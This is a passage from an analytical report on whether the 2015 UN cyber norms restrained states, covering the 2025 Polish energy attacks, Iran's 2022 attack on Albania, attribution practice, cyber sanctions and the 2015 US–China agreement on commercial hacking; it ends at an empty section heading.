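On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the hackers corrupted controllers and deleted system files. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating power. At the heat plant, hackers who had long had access to the network tried to erase its data, but security software stopped them.

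They got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the hackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system there, but the staff reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. The hackers had come in through a private mobile data network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. CERT Polska found that the same settings are common in Poland.

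Two security companies first blamed the attack on Poland's grid on Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. According to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, CERT Polska disagreed and traced the infrastructure used in the attack to hackers with links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The EU and Britain formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 in July 2026, less than seven months after the attack. Britain had taken more than four years to issue its statement on the 2015 blackout. A month before the EU and Britain blamed Centre 16, Putin dismissed European allegations of Russian sabotage and cyber attacks as baseless.

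The Polish case is the clearest test of norm f so far, because Poland was not at war with Russia, the targets were civilian, and nobody has suggested a military purpose or an accident. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) accuses Russia of violating both international law and established norms, and the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* tells Russia to follow the UN framework. Neither says which norm Russia broke. Unlike those two statements, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* gives a figure for the potential harm, saying that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for customers who get heat.

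The hackers were known for spying on energy companies, and CERT Polska had seen no earlier public report of them destroying anything. A defender who found them in a Polish network a year earlier might have classified the intrusion as espionage.

Iran has also become more aggressive since the United States and its allies went to war with it in February 2026. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026) found more attacks on American infrastructure in the second quarter, and for the first time Iran was the state most often identified as an attacker. By December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that a group called CyberAv3ngers had moved from defacing monitoring screens to sabotaging computers that run safety processes at American and British utilities. The war does not generally excuse such attacks, because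 civilian waterworks are not normally military targets.

### Colonial Pipeline and the one act of cooperation

Norm c had its best-known test in May 2021, when criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with the criminals because they were in Russia.

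Norm c refers to "internationally wrongful acts". A lawyer could have argued that only states commit such acts, so the norm doesn't cover a criminal gang. Three weeks after the attack, the UN experts agreed on guidance that mentions non-state actors, which weakened this argument but didn't fully remove it.

Biden met Putin in Geneva in June and handed him a list of 16 sectors that should be off limits to attack. The list supplied, for these two countries, the definition of critical infrastructure that norm f lacks. Putin replied that Russia had answered American requests for information about cyber attacks while the United States had ignored dozens of Russian requests. In July another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, hit up to 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya, and Biden called Putin and asked him to act. The FBI's deputy director said in September that he saw no sign that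 Russia had acted.

On 14 January 2022, the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses and broken up REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of the 14 people detained was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia had evidently been able to find these men all along, so it could not blame a lack of capacity for failing to act in the months before. The raids came while Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, and Russia may have intended them as a bargaining chip.

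Cooperation stopped after the invasion. In April 2022 a senior Russian official said the United States had closed the channel for talks on cyber security. Russian courts convicted eight of the REvil suspects in 2024 and 2025. Four received sentences of up to six years, and the other four were released because of the time already spent in custody.

Of these cases, the arrests come closest to compliance after a complaint. They required the personal attention of two presidents, and the arrangement broke down in the next crisis. It would be harder to repeat now. Britain accuses Russia's intelligence services of giving cybercriminals tasks, and the EU says some criminals and supposed activists act on Russian instructions. If these claims are right, it makes little sense to ask Russia to police these attackers under norm c, because Russia is partly responsible for their attacks.

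### What the incident counts show

Two datasets cover the years before and after 2015. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID) records operations by governments against rival states. It leaves out purely criminal attacks and cases where the attacker's identity is in serious doubt, and it counts a campaign as one incident even if it involved thousands of intrusions. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), led by Heidelberg University, is broader and includes many criminal attacks. Its codebook (EuRepoC, 2023) requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, so a failed attack counts only if the hackers got into the network.

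DCID contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Herrmann calculates an average of nine a year up to 2011 and 36 a year from 2012. The number of rival pairs with at least one incident rose from 20 to 36. Herrmann splits the data in 2012 to check a theory from 2014, so the comparison is not a before-and-after test of the norms. The increase began after 2013, partly because of the conflict in Ukraine, and was well under way when the norms were adopted. But activity stayed high until 2020, so these figures provide no evidence that the norms reduced it.

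Better detection could account for a lot of the increase. Far more companies hunt for intruders than in 2005, and governments that used to keep quiet now publish what they find. Nobody knows what share of operations becomes public, but if it had risen from 10 to 40 percent, for example, the count would have risen fourfold even if the number of operations had stayed the same. A security adviser in Trapnell (2026), *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month*, says that at present, too, visibility has changed more than the volume of attacks.

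The counts are also lopsided. DCID records only seven operations started by the United States against Russia and China between 2012 and 2020. Herrmann says this cannot be right, because American doctrine since 2018 has been to engage adversaries constantly. Victims in Russia and China seldom publicise successful attacks.

EuRepoC's totals need even more care. Its dataset grew from 1,643 incidents in the April 2023 version to 2,889 in *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), just over a year later. Part of that increase came from a change in what the project records, so the added incidents can't be read as one year's attacks. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025) explain in *Cyber Conflict Briefing* that since March 2023 EuRepoC has included attacks on critical infrastructure even when they have no political connection. A plot of the totals would therefore mostly show the effect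 of the new rule rather than whether states respected norm f.

The later quarters are easier to compare with one another. EuRepoC added 224 operations in the third quarter of 2025, 207 in the fourth, 187 in the first quarter of 2026 and 162 in the second. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues put the last figure 9 percent below the long-term average. That average cannot go back to 2000, because EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has only 3,416 incidents for 2000 to 2024, or about 34 a quarter. Fewer operations need not mean less harm. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger found slightly fewer operations for EU countries in 2025 than in 2024, but more victims.

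None of this work isolates the effect of the 2015 norms, and it is hard to see how a study could do so convincingly. Every UN member endorsed them, so there are no non-endorsing members to use as a comparison group. A study could instead compare the growth in attacks on infrastructure after 2015 with the growth in attacks on targets the norms do not mention, such as foreign ministries. That comparison would miss a modest effect, because infrastructure companies have improved their detection at a different pace from ministries, and the law has required some of these companies to report incidents.

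### Why destructive attacks stayed rare

The best evidence for restraint is the low severity of most attacks. Destructive attacks such as blackouts are hard to hide, so better detection should distort their count less than the count of spying. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, by DCID's creators, classes 61 percent of incidents as espionage, 28 percent as simple disruption and only 10.7 percent as more serious attacks that degrade a system. On their ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass death, a few incidents score five or six and none scores higher. Interface knows of no operation that anyone has publicly and directly tied to an injury or death.

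For over a decade, states have had the means to do worse and have mostly not used them. A defender of the norms could cite this restraint, but it began before the norms did. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, two of DCID's creators, proposed their theory of restraint in 2014, based on 110 incidents between 2001 and 2011, nearly all minor. They attributed the restraint to fear of retaliation, of collateral damage and of starting a real war. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, norm f therefore called for little change in what states were already doing.

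Herrmann doubts that fear of retaliation explains it. Incidents multiplied after 2012 without provoking an armed response, and Russia kept most of its operations in Ukraine minor although it was already fighting there. She suggests instead that states use hacking for what it does well, stealing information and disrupting networks. The rise in incidents is the weaker evidence against fear, because states could fear retaliation for severe attacks and still carry out more mild ones. Ukraine is better evidence, because a state that is already firing missiles has much less escalation to fear.

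*In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*, which Depp wrote early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, also stresses how useful attacks are. Russia tried and failed to shut down Ukrainian power generation by hacking, and it took much of the country's internet offline to little effect. Depp argues that if states spare infrastructure in future wars, it will be because such attacks disappoint those who order them, not because of the UN text. Interface thinks that operators rarely try to conform fully to norms but carefully weigh political consequences and the risk of retaliation. On this account, norms can still influence operators indirectly, by making the political consequences worse.

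Both explanations fit the record better than the norms do, and both may be true. China appears to be holding its access in reserve, which suggests that it fears retaliation, or at least wants to save the attack for when it matters. Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that hacking a power grid is less effective than bombing it.

Some attacks also look restrained only because they failed. The hackers who attacked Kyiv in 2016 seem to have wanted lasting damage, and those who attacked Poland certainly did. Iran's Handala group boasted in June 2026 that it could have cut off water in California and had chosen not to, but experts found no sign that it had reached the control systems. All three would count as mild in a dataset that scores attacks by their results.

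Depp hoped that other attackers would learn from the disappointing results of cyberattacks in Ukraine and leave civilian infrastructure alone. Events in Poland and the Iranian campaigns suggest that attackers have not learned this, or that the lesson applies only to wars. A country that wants to hurt a neighbour without bombing it may find cyberattacks worth trying even if they are unreliable.

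## How states attributed and answered breaches

Before answering a cyber attack, a victim has to work out who was behind it. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) divides this work into stages that need different kinds of evidence. In the first, technical stage, investigators search the damaged machines for malware, logs and the internet addresses that the intruders used, and compare what they find with earlier intrusions. Security companies and foreign agencies often help. This stage usually identifies a hacking group, such as Sandworm, but not yet a country.

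To connect the group with a government, the victim needs intelligence about who directs the hackers and a judgment about who would have wanted the attack. Holding that government responsible under international law also requires showing that the hackers belonged to a state body or acted under the state's instructions, direction or control. That can be hard when the hackers are criminals or supposed activists.

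The victim then decides whether to tell anyone. Germany has described how it decides. Any ministry involved can start the process after an incident in German networks or when another state asks Germany to join an accusation. The intelligence agencies and the national cyber security agency collect technical information while the Foreign Office consults allies. The Foreign Office then proposes whether and how to respond, and all the ministries must agree. In the United States, the White House chairs a group that includes the Treasury and Commerce departments as well as the intelligence agencies, so officials who worry about trade take part in the discussion.

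No outside body checks the standard of proof states use for attribution. Australia's first cyber ambassador, Tobias Feakin, told a parliamentary committee that his government tries to get as close as possible to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Why governments keep quiet

An accusation can reveal how the accuser knows who was responsible. A government that has been reading the attackers' messages may lose that access if it publishes what it found. The accused may also retaliate, and a country that depends on trade with China has more to lose by naming China than by naming North Korea. A government that accuses the wrong state will find it harder to persuade anyone next time. Rupp and Paulus add that naming a state can affect whether victims can claim on their insurance, because some policies exclude acts of war.

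Governments can complain in private instead of in public, for example by summoning an ambassador. In *Am Anfang war die Attribution*, which discusses the Obama administration's hesitation, Harnisch and Zettl found that democracies regularly avoided blaming anyone in public. When democracies did speak publicly, they very rarely named a foreign government and preferred phrases such as "state-sponsored".

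Officials sometimes blame a state publicly before their government is ready to do so. After the first blackout caused by a cyberattack in Ukraine, the US deputy energy secretary blamed Russia, but other American officials then said the evidence was not conclusive. The formal US accusation came almost five years after the attack.

Governments have become faster at attributing cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Why Albania's cyberattacks matter to the U.S.*, the United States took eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya but only three to blame it for the Viasat attack.

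### What 164 accusations contained

Rupp and Paulus collected every official public attribution they could find from four governments between May 2014 and May 2023. The total was 164, of which 109 were American, 32 German, 17 Australian and 6 Japanese. The German figure includes statements that the EU made on behalf of its members. A statement and an indictment published together count as two, so the governments attributed fewer than 164 separate operations. The study leaves out accusations against unnamed states, such as Australian prime minister Scott Morrison's warning about a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor".

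The study compares these attributions on 13 points, including who published them, how precisely they identified the attacker and whether they cited earlier commitments. All gave some details of the operation. Only some offered or mentioned evidence, and in a few cases the government said how confident it was. Outsiders therefore often have to take the accusation on trust.

Governments coordinated 25 of the 164 attributions with other countries. The first was in December 2017, when the United States and other countries blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware attack. Coordination became more common over time. An accusation is more credible when several intelligence services have looked at the evidence, and a joint accusation makes it harder for the accused to single out one country for retaliation.

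All four governments attributed the same operation only once, in July 2021, when they blamed Chinese actors for the mass hacking of Microsoft Exchange, software that runs organisations' email. Their positions still differed. Germany spoke through the EU, whose declaration urged the Chinese authorities to act against malicious activity from their territory. That is closer to a complaint under norm c, against letting others misuse one's territory, than to an accusation that the Chinese state did the hacking. NATO expressed solidarity with the victims and acknowledged that Britain, Canada and the United States had blamed China.

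References to the UN norms became more common after 2018, but Rupp and Paulus still describe them as limited. Many were indirect, such as a complaint about "irresponsible behaviour". Germany never cited the norms when it spoke in its own name. In three declarations, the EU said that the conduct contradicted the norms of responsible behaviour, but did not specify which norm. Only one of the 164 attributions accused a state of failing to comply with a particular norm, and none described a specific violation of international law.

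The two omissions are probably connected, given norm f's condition about international law. Rupp and Paulus suggest that governments may also be vague because they fear that if they set out an exact threshold, attackers will operate just below it.

*The Cyber Normative Power of the Factual* (Paulus, Rupp and Herpig, 2025), a follow-up study, treats the same 164 attributions as state practice that may shape norms outside diplomatic documents. It finds that the four governments' practices vary significantly but converge in some areas. All four are Western allies, so agreement with other governments on how to accuse a state responsibly is likely to be harder.

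### Iran's attack on Albania

The only attribution that named a norm concerned Albania. The country shelters about 3,000 people associated with the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group it took in at the request of the United States. *Iran's Balkan front* (Zaimi, 2022) describes the years of hostility that followed. Albania expelled Iran's ambassador in 2018 and two more diplomats in 2020.

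The hackers got into the Albanian government's network about 14 months before they did any damage. FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) reports that they used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, then spent about a year reading and copying email, which looked like ordinary espionage. In July 2022 they logged in to a print server and used it to spread a program that encrypted files across the network. Once defenders began to respond, the hackers switched to software that wiped disks.

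Albania's government technology agency had to temporarily close public access to its online services. The country provides 95 percent of its government services online, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyber operations.

A group calling itself Homeland Justice claimed the attack and implied that its members were Albanian citizens. Albania hired Microsoft and the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the FBI also investigated. Mandiant recognised malware that pointed to hackers linked to Iran. Microsoft connected the groups involved to Iran's intelligence ministry. In the ransom note, the attackers complained about taxes being spent on the "terrorists" of Durrës, the city near the MEK's camp, and the attack came eight days before the MEK was due to hold a summit there.

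On 7 September, less than eight weeks after the attack, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Albania was the first country known to have cut diplomatic ties over a cyber attack. It considered invoking Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, but decided against it. In a letter to the United Nations, Albania called the attack an "aggression" and a blatant breach of the norms.

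The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) was more specific, accusing Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public and noting that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical. Citing Albania's view addressed one weakness of norm f, which is that each state decides for itself what is critical. The statement also omitted the norm's condition about international law, so the United States could allege a breach without arguing that the attack was illegal.

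Two days later the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, Esmail Khatib. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Intelligence Ministry* (2022) notes that the ministry was already sanctioned under three other executive orders, for supporting terrorism and for human rights abuses. Other sanctions already restricted Iran's dealings with American companies, as SC Media noted at the time, so the new ones can't have changed much.

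Iran denied the accusation. According to Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, an Iranian spokesman said that Iran condemned any use of cyberspace to attack other countries' infrastructure. But on 9 September, the day of the American sanctions, hackers struck the Albanian police system that records border crossings, forcing the authorities to suspend it and causing queues at the border. The FBI and CISA observed that this second wave of attacks closely followed Albania's accusation and the break in relations. Over the next two months, Homeland Justice leaked police and intelligence files, including the personal details of 600 Albanian intelligence officers.

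The attacks went on for years. Homeland Justice has since claimed operations against Albania's parliament, national airline, telecoms companies and statistics agency, and The Record reports another that disrupted transport services and kindergarten enrolment in Tirana. In March 2026 the parliament confirmed a further breach, in which intruders deleted data from staff accounts, according to Tirana Times' *Albanian Parliament Under Cyberattack Linked to Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel had begun bombing Tehran shortly before, but the group said it was punishing Albania for supporting the MEK.

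Albania did nearly everything that advocates of accountability ask for. It found the attackers and named them quickly, its allies backed it, and both Albania and the United States imposed penalties. In terms of the earlier deterrence calculation, those penalties were still too small. Iran lost its embassy in a small country, and the United States imposed a fourth set of sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

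The penalty may have helped in another way. Zaimi expected later attacks to be less intense because Iran's spies had lost the embassy they worked from in Albania. But without it, hacking was their main remaining means of attack.

Iran may also have thought it was itself responding to a breach. A group called Predatory Sparrow had hacked Iranian railways and steel makers, and Homeland Justice's logo alluded to that group. Microsoft's analysts thought the Albanian targets were deliberately chosen to mirror earlier attacks on Iran. A government that believes it is retaliating is unlikely to feel much shame when accused of breaking a norm.

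### From statements to counter-operations

The table gives one example of each main type of response.

| Response | Possible cost to the accused | Example | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Reputation | The US and four allies blamed China for Volt Typhoon, May 2023 | China denied it; US agencies were still warning of the group's access in February 2024 |
| Indictment | Named officers risk arrest abroad | The US charged six GRU officers, October 2020 | Russia attacked Viasat in February 2022 |
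| Sanctions | Frozen assets, travel bans, lost business | The US sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry, September 2022 | Leaks and attacks continued |
| Expulsion | Lost diplomats and spies | Albania closed Iran's embassy, September 2022 | A second attack came two days later |
| Counter-operation | Lost tools and access | The US disrupted a China-backed campaign, August 2026 | Too recent to judge |

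Since May 2019, the EU has been able to sanction people and organisations for cyber attacks. It freezes their assets, bans individuals from travelling to the EU and forbids anyone in the EU to give them money. In 2024 the sanctions covered 14 people and four organisations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Cyber-attacks*.

The EU has used this power more often in 2026. In March it listed two Chinese companies, the two founders of one of them and an Iranian company (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities*, 2026). One of the Chinese companies had allegedly supplied products that hackers used to compromise more than 65,000 devices. In July the EU added nine people and four entities linked to Russia, its largest cyber sanctions package according to its diplomatic service (EEAS, *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, 2026).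 This was also the first time the EU and Britain had imposed cyber sanctions simultaneously (Zagaris, *EU Imposes Sanctions on Russia for Cyber-Attacks and Destabilizing Activities*, 2026). In November the EU listed one more entity for attacks on government bodies, infrastructure and companies (Council of the EU, *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities*, 2026).

The EU has renewed its cyber sanctions until May 2027, and eight states outside the EU, including Albania, have said they will follow them (The Brussels Times, *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions*, 2026).

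EU cyber sanctions can only target people and organisations, and legally they don't count as an accusation against a state. To accuse a state, all 27 members have to agree on a separate statement. The German think tank SWP studied the attribution of five cyber attacks that led to sanctions and found that the EU also relies heavily on intelligence from the United States and Britain. One of the five was the 2015 hack of the German parliament, for which the EU couldn't impose cyber sanctions on anyone until it created the sanctions regime in 2019.

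How much sanctions hurt depends on the target. They do little to a Russian intelligence officer who has no savings in Europe and no plans to go there, but a company that rents out servers can lose customers and suppliers. The July package included Media Land, a Russian firm that supports other people's attacks through "bulletproof" hosting, a service known for ignoring complaints about its customers. Sanctions on firms like this seem more promising than sanctions on officers, though it is too early to know whether attackers will just move to another host.

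Some responses aim to make the next attack less rewarding. After the 2022 attack on Albania, US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, sent a team there for its first defensive operation in the country, according to Crisis Group. This kind of help can work even if the attacker doesn't fear punishment. Homeland Justice still breached the parliament in 2026, but the damage might have been worse without the help.

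None of the attackers in the table pulled back after a public response, and at least one should have if such responses had a large effect. This doesn't prove that responses are useless, because each row pairs a response with something bad that happened afterwards, and nobody can see the attacks that fear of sanctions may have prevented. Governments also respond mostly to their most active adversaries, who would probably have kept attacking anyway.

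Two other cases offer better evidence of an effect. The United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, and China later promised not to steal trade secrets. Russia arrested the REvil ransomware gang after the American and Russian presidents had discussed the problem directly. In both cases the accused government was also negotiating with its accuser and had something to gain from a deal, whereas Iran had no such prospect with Albania.

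Victim states hold back partly on purpose. Interface cites research that describes cyber operations as "pressure relief", a limited way for rivals to act against each other without escalating. If governments value that, they will be reluctant to respond to an operation harshly enough to start a wider conflict.

### Accusations from China and Russia

China began publishing its own attributions in 2020. In 2022 it accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking a Chinese military research university. Russia's FSB said in June 2023 that the NSA had compromised thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats. Rupp and Paulus, who report both cases, add that China has reportedly made accusations privately at summits, especially when Western governments criticised its spying.

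The two public accusations by China and Russia concern espionage, which the UN norms do not cover. They still let both countries present hacking as something everyone does. This reply is hard to dismiss because many Western attributions also concern espionage.

Russia's other reply is that its accusers offer no proof. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's report *欧盟以从事网络攻击为由对与俄罗斯有关的9名个人和4家公司实施制裁* (2026) says the EU imposed its July sanctions without supporting evidence. This complaint has some merit as a general point about attribution, since only some official accusations mention any evidence. It is weaker for the attack on Poland's energy sites, because CERT Polska had published two technical reports on it.

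### Proposals for an attribution body

A neutral attribution body could help countries that trust neither the United States nor China. A 2017 RAND report called for "stateless attribution", and the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt examined an international mechanism in 2020. At the UN, China has asked for an impartial body. Several Western governments have asked for less. The United States and Switzerland wanted more guidance on attribution, and Germany wanted states to exchange good practice. The UN experts agreed in 2021 only that future work could consider how to develop common understandings.

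The case for having a body of neutral experts investigate attacks is strongest for states that cannot do so themselves. These states now depend on a company or a powerful ally, whose motives other governments may distrust. A neutral finding might persuade more countries to join a response.

The main difficulty is evidence. The best proof that a government ordered an attack often comes from spying on that government, and no intelligence service will hand such material to a body on which the accused may have a seat. A body that saw only technical evidence could often identify the hacking group responsible but would struggle to establish who gave the orders. China's support for such a body may be sincere, but the body would also give China a reason to call any national accusation premature until it had reported.

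An attribution body would have added little in Albania, because two companies and the FBI had already blamed Iran and the response still failed to stop it. Such a body could make more difference where a few Western governments accuse a state and most others stay silent.

### Whether naming builds norms

Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House adviser on cyber security, defended the accusation against Iran by saying, "You make rules stick through action". She argued that many UN cyber norms grow out of existing customs, so governments have to show what they consider acceptable. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) makes a similar case, using the Albanian example and data on attributions from 2000 to 2023. It argues that each accusation expresses disapproval, and that many together can become an international practice that holds attackers to account.

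More governments now join each other's accusations, and Albania's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs cited the norms when it backed the EU and British measures against Russia. According to SWP's *The Attribution Dividend*, governments have also begun to attribute espionage that prepares for sabotage, after concentrating on disruption in the past. The wording of norm f barely covers such preparation, so repeated accusations may be extending the norm in practice.

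Iran's denial is also some evidence. Its spokesman could have claimed a right to attack Albania for sheltering the MEK, but he condemned attacks on infrastructure instead. That was easy to say, but it means Iran publicly accepts the rule, which would make it awkward to claim later that no such rule exists.

One objection to public attribution is that naming a culprit when little else happens shows others that they can commit the same breach without serious consequences. According to Lawfare, interference in other countries' politics is relatively common and has yet to meet a strong response. Governments may also fail to live up to the norms they promote. *Transnationale Verantwortung und Normemergenz im Cyberraum*, a German study of the duty to stop attacks from one's own territory, found that even the norm's leading advocates did not show in practice that they fully recognised it.

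This objection is stronger against the claim that naming the violator is enough than against naming it at all. A victim that says nothing also lets the breach pass, and leaves other potential victims without a warning. Public attribution makes it easier for allies to agree on sanctions later. The evidence so far suggests that naming violators has built agreement among governments that already wanted the rule, but has had little visible effect on those that break it.

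Vagueness weakens an attribution even with friendly audiences. If an accusation mentions only "irresponsible behaviour", a third country can't tell whether the accuser objects to the spying, the damage or the choice of target. Saying which norm the attacker broke would demand little of a government compared with imposing sanctions, but the four governments did it in only one of 164 attributions.

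## The US–China agreement of 2015 on commercial hacking

In September 2015, two months after the UN published its experts' eleven norms, the United States and China promised each other not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Like the norms, the promise was voluntary and had no inspectors. But it involved only two countries and covered a single practice. The United States had also threatened sanctions beforehand, and private security companies were already watching Chinese hackers closely. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell steeply around that time, though it is much less clear that the promise caused the drop.

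### From indictment to agreement

American officials regard spying on foreign governments and economies as normal, but object to spying for the benefit of particular companies. In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army, with stealing information useful to Chinese firms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes these as the first such charges against state hackers. The alleged victims were five companies and a steelworkers' union. One officer allegedly copied pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company there. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its production costs and its lawyers' messages about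 a trade case.

China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon (2014), in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*, reported. Many people in Washington were sceptical too. Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution wondered whether the indictment was just "a very sophisticated form of legal PR". Two years later none of the five had appeared in an American court, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*

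In April 2015 President Obama gave himself the power to freeze the property of people and organisations involved in serious hacking. *The New Norms* (Maurer 2016) describes what followed. In July an American official told reporters that the government was seriously considering sanctions on China. In August the national security adviser, Susan Rice, visited Beijing and raised the possibility of punitive measures. China soon sent its domestic security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington. On 16 September, nine days before the agreement, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*).

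### What the two governments promised

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contain the same sentence, under which neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

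The condition about intent exempts many kinds of spying. Either government may still steal the plans of a fighter jet, or read a company's emails to learn about trade policy, as long as the material is for its own use. The agreement also did not cover the theft of 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which American officials blamed on China that year. But its wording applies to victims in any country, so a Chinese government hacker who stole a German company's designs to help a Chinese competitor would violate it.

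Obama said the United States did not steal trade secrets for commercial gain, so by its own account it had nothing to change. But China's promise could have been deep, in Downs and colleagues' sense, if its government had been behind the thefts and wanted them to continue.

The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help dealing with malicious cyber activity, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that they had held two rounds of talks by June 2016, and that China's public security ministry said in August that the hotline was working.

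The agreement did not provide for inspections. At his press conference with Xi, Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). He added that he could still use sanctions, including for past hacking. Xi had told him privately that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked only that China not sponsor the thefts and that it act against private hackers when it learned of them.

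The wording spread quickly. China and Britain issued a joint statement with very similar language on 22 October, and a week later Bloomberg reported a similar deal between China and Germany. In November the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, repeated the promise in their communiqué, but they had no sanctions in preparation against anyone. Canada reached its own agreement with China in 2017.

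### What FireEye counted

The most detailed figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. From February 2013 to May 2016, it found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The data came from devices on customers' networks, FireEye's monitoring for clients, and investigations after break-ins.

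FireEye charted the monthly totals without giving exact values, so the figures below come from press accounts and a FireEye analyst.

| Date | Active intrusions | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Over 60 | A security firm exposed Unit 61398 |
| April 2014 | Over 70 | The indictment followed in May |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 | Obama's sanctions order followed in April |
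| September 2015 | About 10, or about two dozen | Obama and Xi announced the agreement |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | The second round of talks followed in June |

The figures for April 2014 and May 2016 are from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). For September 2015, MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) gives 10 a month before the agreement, while a FireEye analyst writing in The Cipher Brief gave a figure of about two dozen. MIT Technology Review also dates the peak to September 2013 instead of April 2014.

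These figures count the intrusions under way in a given month. If FireEye had counted each of the 262 compromises only in the month it began, the monthly average over 40 months would have been under seven, so many intrusions must have lasted a long time. The total could therefore fall either because hackers broke into fewer networks or because defenders removed them sooner. New break-ins may also have begun to decline before the total did.

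### A decline that began too early

Reuters reported in June 2016 that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years and that China appeared to be abiding by the agreement (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, Fortune, 2016). The decline was reasonable evidence that China was complying, but not that the agreement had caused the decline.

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The total fell by at least 65 between its peak and May 2016. About 90 percent of that fall came before the agreement if the total was 10 just beforehand, or about 70 percent if it was two dozen.

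A government that plans to make a promise may change its behaviour first, as Simmons and Hopkins argued about the IMF. This could partly explain why intrusions dropped further in the summer of 2015, before Xi's visit. FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. An expected promise is a poor explanation for the earlier drop in mid-2014, when China had just broken off cyber cooperation and there was no sign of a deal. FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, Daniel McWhorter, concluded that China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. That makes the agreement a good example of Downs and colleagues' argument that states often comply with agreements that require little change from what they would have done anyway.

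The effect may have been smaller. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua 2017), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, used FireEye's figures and other data on the volume of attacks and found that the agreement sped up a decline that was already under way. A later internal FireEye study found a dramatic decrease after September 2015 in Chinese spying on Western companies involved in genetic research. That field was still a priority in China's five-year plan, so a loss of interest in the technology cannot explain the decrease. But CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported no change in Chinese activity by mid-October 2015, though three weeks was a short time for orders to reach every hacker.

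The agreement may also have helped keep the number of intrusions low after the decline. The analyst in The Cipher Brief thought the agreement "locked in" the trend. This is plausible but hard to test with FireEye's totals, because so few intrusions were left to prevent.

### Pressure, reform, stealth and new targets

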